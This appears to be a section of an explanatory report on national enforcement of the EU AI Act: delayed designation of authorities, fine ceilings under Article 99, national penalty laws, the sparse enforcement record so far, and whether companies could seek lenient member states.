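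Late technical standards are a weaker explanation. The Omnibus cites them as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The Commission also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidelines on classifying high-risk systems, and still hadn't published them three weeks later, according to the law firm Heuking (2026). Without the guidelines, an authority would have struggled to estimate how many systems it would supervise and how many specialists it needed. But a parliament can name an authority without the standards or the guidelines, as Denmark and Lithuania did.

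Waiting for the Omnibus also cannot explain why governments missed the deadline, because the Commission proposed it only in November 2025, after the deadline. The proposal may have slowed them afterwards, because it moved some AI systems from national supervision to the AI Office. Until it became law in July 2026, a government drafting a bill could not be sure which powers its authorities would keep. That would have been a sensible reason to wait, but the evidence that any government did so is circumstantial. The Bundestag passed the German law in June, before the Omnibus took effect.

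### Staff and money

Naming an authority is little evidence that it can do the work, and there are few public figures on staff and budgets. Germany's are the most detailed, but they are planning figures from March 2026: 43 posts for the Bundesnetzagentur and €49 million a year across all public authorities. They do not show how many people the agency has hired.

The Bundesnetzagentur's 43 posts look modest for an authority responsible for most AI systems in the EU's largest economy, even though other authorities share the work. For comparison, the EU-level unit that evaluates advanced AI models had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), but it examines only a small number of very capable models.

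Comparable figures for small states would be more informative. In Cyprus, one commissioner is both the notifying authority and the only market surveillance authority that the Future of Life Institute lists, so the country's ability to enforce the Act probably depends largely on one office's staff.

Governments were supposed to send the Commission the first of their two-yearly reports on their authorities' staff and funding by 2 August 2025. None of these reports appears to be public. Most governments could not have written a full report on time, because they had not yet designated the authorities it had to cover.

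### Pressure from Brussels

The Commission began by reminding all 27 governments of their upcoming obligations under the AI Act, in a letter that Roberto Viola, its director-general for digital policy, signed on 25 June 2025. Officials sent it the next morning as a "courtesy reminder". Estonia's justice and digital ministry has a copy of the letter, *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), in its public document register, but Estonia still had no AI Act authority a year later.

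Viola asked each government to notify its authorities and contact point, its penalty rules and its report on resources by 2 August. The annex went further:

- A government that had departed from the Act's default choices for products or finance had to justify this and explain how the authorities would coordinate.
- For police, migration and justice, it had to show that the chosen authority met the stricter conditions on independence.
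- If it had not yet adopted the necessary law, it had to list the remaining steps, give an expected date and name any political obstacles.

*EU Commission piles pressure on national authorities to be ready* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported on 28 July that the Commission was still pressing governments in the last week before the deadline. The Commission had also sent them a template for assessing whether their authorities were adequate.

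The Commission's formal power is the infringement procedure. It first sends the state a letter of formal notice, then a reasoned opinion if the reply is unsatisfactory, and can finally take the state to the EU Court of Justice. Machine Herald (2026), a news site that publishes AI-written articles, reported on 23 April that the Commission had announced no infringement case over missing AI Act authorities. This evidence is weak and seven months old, but no later case is known.

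The Commission does use the infringement procedure when states fail to name authorities. On 19 November 2026 it opened cases against Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland over missing authorities under the EU's Deforestation Regulation, according to EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026). Bulgaria received a letter even though it had named authorities for every commodity except rubber. By that standard, a partial designation like Denmark's or Spain's would not protect a state from a case under the AI Act.

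Member states had to name their deforestation authorities by 30 December 2023, and the Commission waited almost three years after that deadline before sending letters. At the same pace, it would send its first letters over the AI Act in the summer of 2028, after the high-risk rules for recruitment, credit scoring and policing have begun to apply.

### What a missing authority means

If the call centre that scores its employees' voices for anger is in Germany, an employee can complain to the Bundesnetzagentur. In Denmark she can go to the Agency for Digital Government, because the first Danish law covers emotion recognition at work. In Austria, according to the June entries, she would find a service desk that offers information but has no power to inspect the call centre or order it to stop. She could still complain to the data protection authority, since recordings of her voice are personal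 data, but it would apply data protection law and not the AI Act's ban.

A person in Denmark who wants to complain about an unlabelled deepfake is no better off than one in Austria. Johan Busse, who chairs Denmark's Data Ethics Council, told the news agency Ritzau in August that a citizen who discovers such a deepfake has no real way to complain, although the rules already bind companies and public bodies.

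When one state's ban on a piece of software takes effect across the Union, another state without a market surveillance authority has nobody to enforce it, so the software could remain in use there.

Companies must meet their duties under the Act even where the state has no inspector. Andreas Holbak Espersen of the Confederation of Danish Industry complained that companies cannot put off compliance until the next parliamentary year, and should be able to expect an authority that offers guidance. In such a state, a provider that is unsure whether its product falls under a ban has no national authority to ask. If another state bans the product, the provider also has no home authority to object on its behalf within the 30 days allowed for prohibited practices.

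A missing notifying authority mainly affects testing firms, which must apply to the authority in their own country to become notified bodies. A Croatian firm therefore cannot become a notified body until Croatia has a notifying authority. Pinto adds that slow states may make their own companies less competitive, because speed to market matters in this industry.

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk requirements, so a state that designates its authority in early 2027 may seem to have lost little. Until those requirements apply, the authority has no high-risk documentation to check and no serious incidents to investigate.

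For high-risk systems this is partly right, but states have less time than it seems. Germany took five and a half months to get from a cabinet bill to a law in force, and Luxembourg's bill had still not passed in June, after eighteen months. A state that starts drafting now has one year before the Annex III requirements apply, and in that year it must also recruit people who understand both AI and product law. Notifying authorities need to be working even sooner, because they must approve notified bodies before those bodies can assess anything.

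The argument fails for the prohibitions, the transparency duties and the right to complain, which already apply. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, shows that the amendment that postponed the high-risk rules also added the prohibition on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material. That prohibition has applied since 2 December, but people who find such images of themselves cannot turn to a national AI Act authority to enforce it if their state has none.

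## What fines can national authorities impose, and what have they enforced?

Article 99 of the AI Act sets the maximum fines that national authorities can impose and leaves most other decisions about penalties to the member states. These maximums have applied since 2 August 2025. A brief search in English and German on 6 December 2026 found no national fine under the Act.

### The three ceilings

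The table shows the maximum fines as amended by the Omnibus, taken from Osborne Clarke's consolidated text. The percentages are of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year.

| Breach | Fixed amount | Share of turnover | Which figure is the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | €35 million | 7% | The lower one for SMEs, the higher one for all other companies |
| Most other duties | €15 million | 3% | The lower one for SMEs and small mid-caps, the higher one for larger companies |
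| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to an authority or notified body | €7.5 million | 1% | The lower one for SMEs and small mid-caps, the higher one for larger companies |

A small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. Small mid-caps are the next size up, with fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million.

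If a group with an annual turnover of €2 billion uses a banned system, the maximum fine is 7% of its turnover, or €140 million, because that is more than €35 million. A small independent firm with a turnover of €10 million is an SME, so the lower figure applies and its maximum fine is 7% of turnover, or €700,000. Without the SME rule, the maximum would be €35 million, more than three times the firm's annual turnover.

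The Omnibus extended the lower figure to small mid-caps, except for prohibited practices. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million that fails to label a deepfake now risks a fine of at most €3 million, down from €15 million under the old rule. If it uses a banned system, the maximum is still €35 million, which is 35% of its turnover. An SME with a turnover of €50 million risks at most €3.5 million for a prohibited practice, but that maximum rises to €35 million once it outgrows the SME category.

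The middle row covers the main duties for high-risk systems, the obligations of notified bodies and the transparency rules. The Omnibus added the duty of a system's original provider and component suppliers to help whoever takes over as provider. Most of this row has no practical effect until the high-risk requirements apply in December 2027. The transparency rules are the exception. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that companies have risked these fines since 2 August 2026 if, for example, their chatbots do not identify themselves as automated.

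An authority must weigh all the circumstances when it sets a fine up to the ceiling. For the call centre that scores its employees' voices for anger, it would consider how many people the software scored, for how long and with what harm. It would also consider whether the managers knew about the ban, whether they reported the breach themselves and how far they cooperated. It should take into account fines that other authorities have imposed for the same infringement, or under other laws for the same conduct. Article 99 sets no amount for any of these factors, so two authorities could agree on the facts and still impose very different fines.

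### What each state decides

National penalties must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", and companies must be able to challenge them in court. Within those limits, each state can add warnings and other non-monetary measures. It also decides how far its own public bodies can be fined and whether an authority or a court imposes the fine.

**Germany.** *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (Simmons & Simmons, 2026) reports that the Bundesrat approved the law on 10 July 2026. The law has been in force since 29 July. Under the text the Bundestag adopted, each authority imposes fines in its own field. The law sets aside the usual German rule that ties a company's fine to an offence by one of its managers. If a company contests a fine, prosecutors can drop the case only with the consent of the authority that imposed it.

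Germany also set its own fines of up to €50,000 for breaches that Article 99 does not list. These include refusing to hand over documents on a high-risk system, skipping a required assessment of its effects on fundamental rights, and failing to explain a decision to the person it affects. A provider that sends the authority misleading documents therefore risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, while one that refuses to send any may risk only €50,000, unless the authority can treat the refusal as a failure to demonstrate that the system complies.

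German authorities cannot fine public bodies. If a city council's telephone service tracks its employees' anger, the responsible authority can still order it to stop. The EU is stricter with its own institutions, which the European Data Protection Supervisor can fine up to €1.5 million for a prohibited practice.

Italy named its authorities in October 2025 but took another year to adapt the rest of its law to the Act. The government approved draft decrees on 10 June 2026, Federica Meta reported in *AI, dal Cdm ok ai decreti* (2026). Legislative Decree 179 followed on 7 October and took effect on 23 October, according to Studio Cataldi's *L'attuazione italiana dell'AI Act*.

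**Finland.** Under the Finnish law, in force since 1 January 2026, the supervising authority can impose fines of up to €100,000 itself, and a sanctions board attached to Traficom decides on higher fines.

**Denmark.** Danish law does not provide for the administrative fines usual in the EU. The recitals of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) explain that Danish courts impose such fines as criminal penalties, and Article 99 of the AI Act allows the same approach. Denmark's AI law has been in force since August 2025, but it covers only seven of the AI Act's prohibitions and provides no penalty for unlabelled deepfakes.

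Spain's bill, still a draft in June 2026, is unusual because it sets both minimum and maximum fines. In the version the government presented in March 2025, fines for prohibited practices would range from €7.5 million to €35 million, or from 2% to 7% of worldwide turnover, with lower amounts possible for SMEs.

### What happens without a penalty law

Member states had to notify the Commission of their penalty rules by 2 August 2025, but most of the countries covered by Cullen International's *Only a few EU countries have designated competent authorities* (2026) still had no national AI law in April 2026.

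An authority can impose a fine only under national law, which must also set out a procedure that lets the company defend itself. Until a state passes such a law, a company there can break the Act without risking a national fine under it. Before Germany passed its law, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch argued that the Act's bans could not work effectively there while people had no supervisory body to complain to.

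The company's conduct is still unlawful, and a customer or employee may be able to rely on that in a civil court. Since 27 July 2026 the Act has also been on the EU's list of laws that approved consumer organisations can enforce through collective actions. Such actions could help people misled by an undisclosed chatbot, but not the call centre's employees, because the procedure protects only consumers. If personal data are involved, the data protection authority can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover under the GDPR.

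It is less clear whether authorities can fine breaches that ended before the national law took effect. Suppose a German call centre switched off its anger-detection software in June 2026, a month before the German law took effect. The company would argue that it cannot be punished under a law that did not yet exist. But for prohibited practices, the German law treats Article 99 as the source of the offence and adds only the procedure, so the Bundesnetzagentur could argue that the offence has existed since August 2025. No court is known to have decided the point, and a cautious authority would start with breaches that continued after 29 July.

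### What the authorities have done so far

The clearest example of national enforcement is in Denmark, where the Agency for Digital Government completed its first checks on prohibited practices in September 2026. These checks are not known to have led to any fines.

In Germany, the Bundesnetzagentur has taken complaints about any breach of the Act since 29 July. Other German market surveillance authorities must send it a copy of each complaint they handle, so it should eventually be able to say how many people have complained nationwide. Its president, Klaus Müller, described the agency in its new role as "an enabler and point of contact", which suggests that it will begin with advice more often than with fines.

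The agency may have little choice. *Bundesnetzagentur (BNetzA): Aufsicht ohne Aufseher* (Moraht, 2026) reported on 26 August that the government planned no more posts for the agency's work on digital services and platforms, although it now enforces several EU digital laws and had far fewer staff than it was calculated to need.

National authorities can also propose joint investigations with the European Commission, according to its *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* page. The December search found no joint investigations and no national orders against companies, but it was too limited to rule out a small case that only the local press covered. Some low-quality websites claim that authorities issued fines or notices in early 2026, but no reliable source supports these claims.

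The short record is not surprising, because the chapter on market surveillance has applied only since 2 August 2026 and a contested case could easily last longer than four months. Better evidence should come from the annual reports on fines that the states must send to the Commission. The Bundesnetzagentur's independent chamber must submit its first report to the German parliament by 31 March 2027, but it will probably contain little, because the high-risk rules for police, migration and justice will not yet apply.

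In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called incidents at AI companies the first enforcement test of the rules. These incidents are a matter for the Commission, not national authorities. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month.

Some older national fines involving AI were for breaches of data protection law, not the AI Act. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI €30.5 million under the GDPR for building a database of faces from images on the internet, a practice the AI Act now bans. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints (about €700,000) after the bank used AI to detect emotions in recorded customer calls. The AI Act does not ban such software if it analyses only customers.

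### Could companies choose a lenient state?

Under the GDPR, the authority in the country of a company's main EU office leads cross-border cases. Critics have long complained that this gave Ireland, where many technology companies have that office, too much influence over how strictly Europe enforces the law. The AI Act could create a similar incentive for leniency, because it caps fines but sets no minimum. A state could formally comply while fining companies only a few thousand euros, or never fining anyone. The Commission could object that such penalties are not dissuasive, but that would take years.

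A company that sells AI systems benefits less from being based in a lenient state than it did under the GDPR. The Act has no lead authority, so any state where the system is on sale or in use can open a case. An order from one strict authority can lead to a ban across the Union, which for many providers would cost more than a fine. Some of the largest companies cannot choose a national supervisor for the systems they build on their own models, because the AI Office supervises those systems.

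A provider can still benefit from a friendly authority in its home state. Foreign inspectors depend on that authority for evidence from the provider's offices, and it can object to another state's ban. A small fine at home might also protect the provider from penalties elsewhere. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled, in a case about Volkswagen's emissions software, that a final penalty in one member state can bar a second penalty for the same facts in another. A provider might therefore prefer to settle early and cheaply at home, although other authorities could argue that sales in their own countries are separate facts.

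The GDPR has better tools than the AI Act for limiting differences between member states. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) points to the GDPR's new procedural rules for cross-border cases and a European board that can issue guidance and opinions. Under the AI Act, the Commission can settle disputes over a ban but has no similar power to correct a national fine that is too low.

Location matters more for deployers. If a call centre moves from Germany to Austria, its employees are no longer within the Bundesnetzagentur's reach, and nobody in Austria can fine it under the Act while the country has no authority or penalty rules. Few companies would move for that reason alone, given what wages and offices cost, and the advantage would end when Austria passes its law. Companies also cannot yet tell which states with penalty rules will be lenient, because there are no national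 fines to compare.
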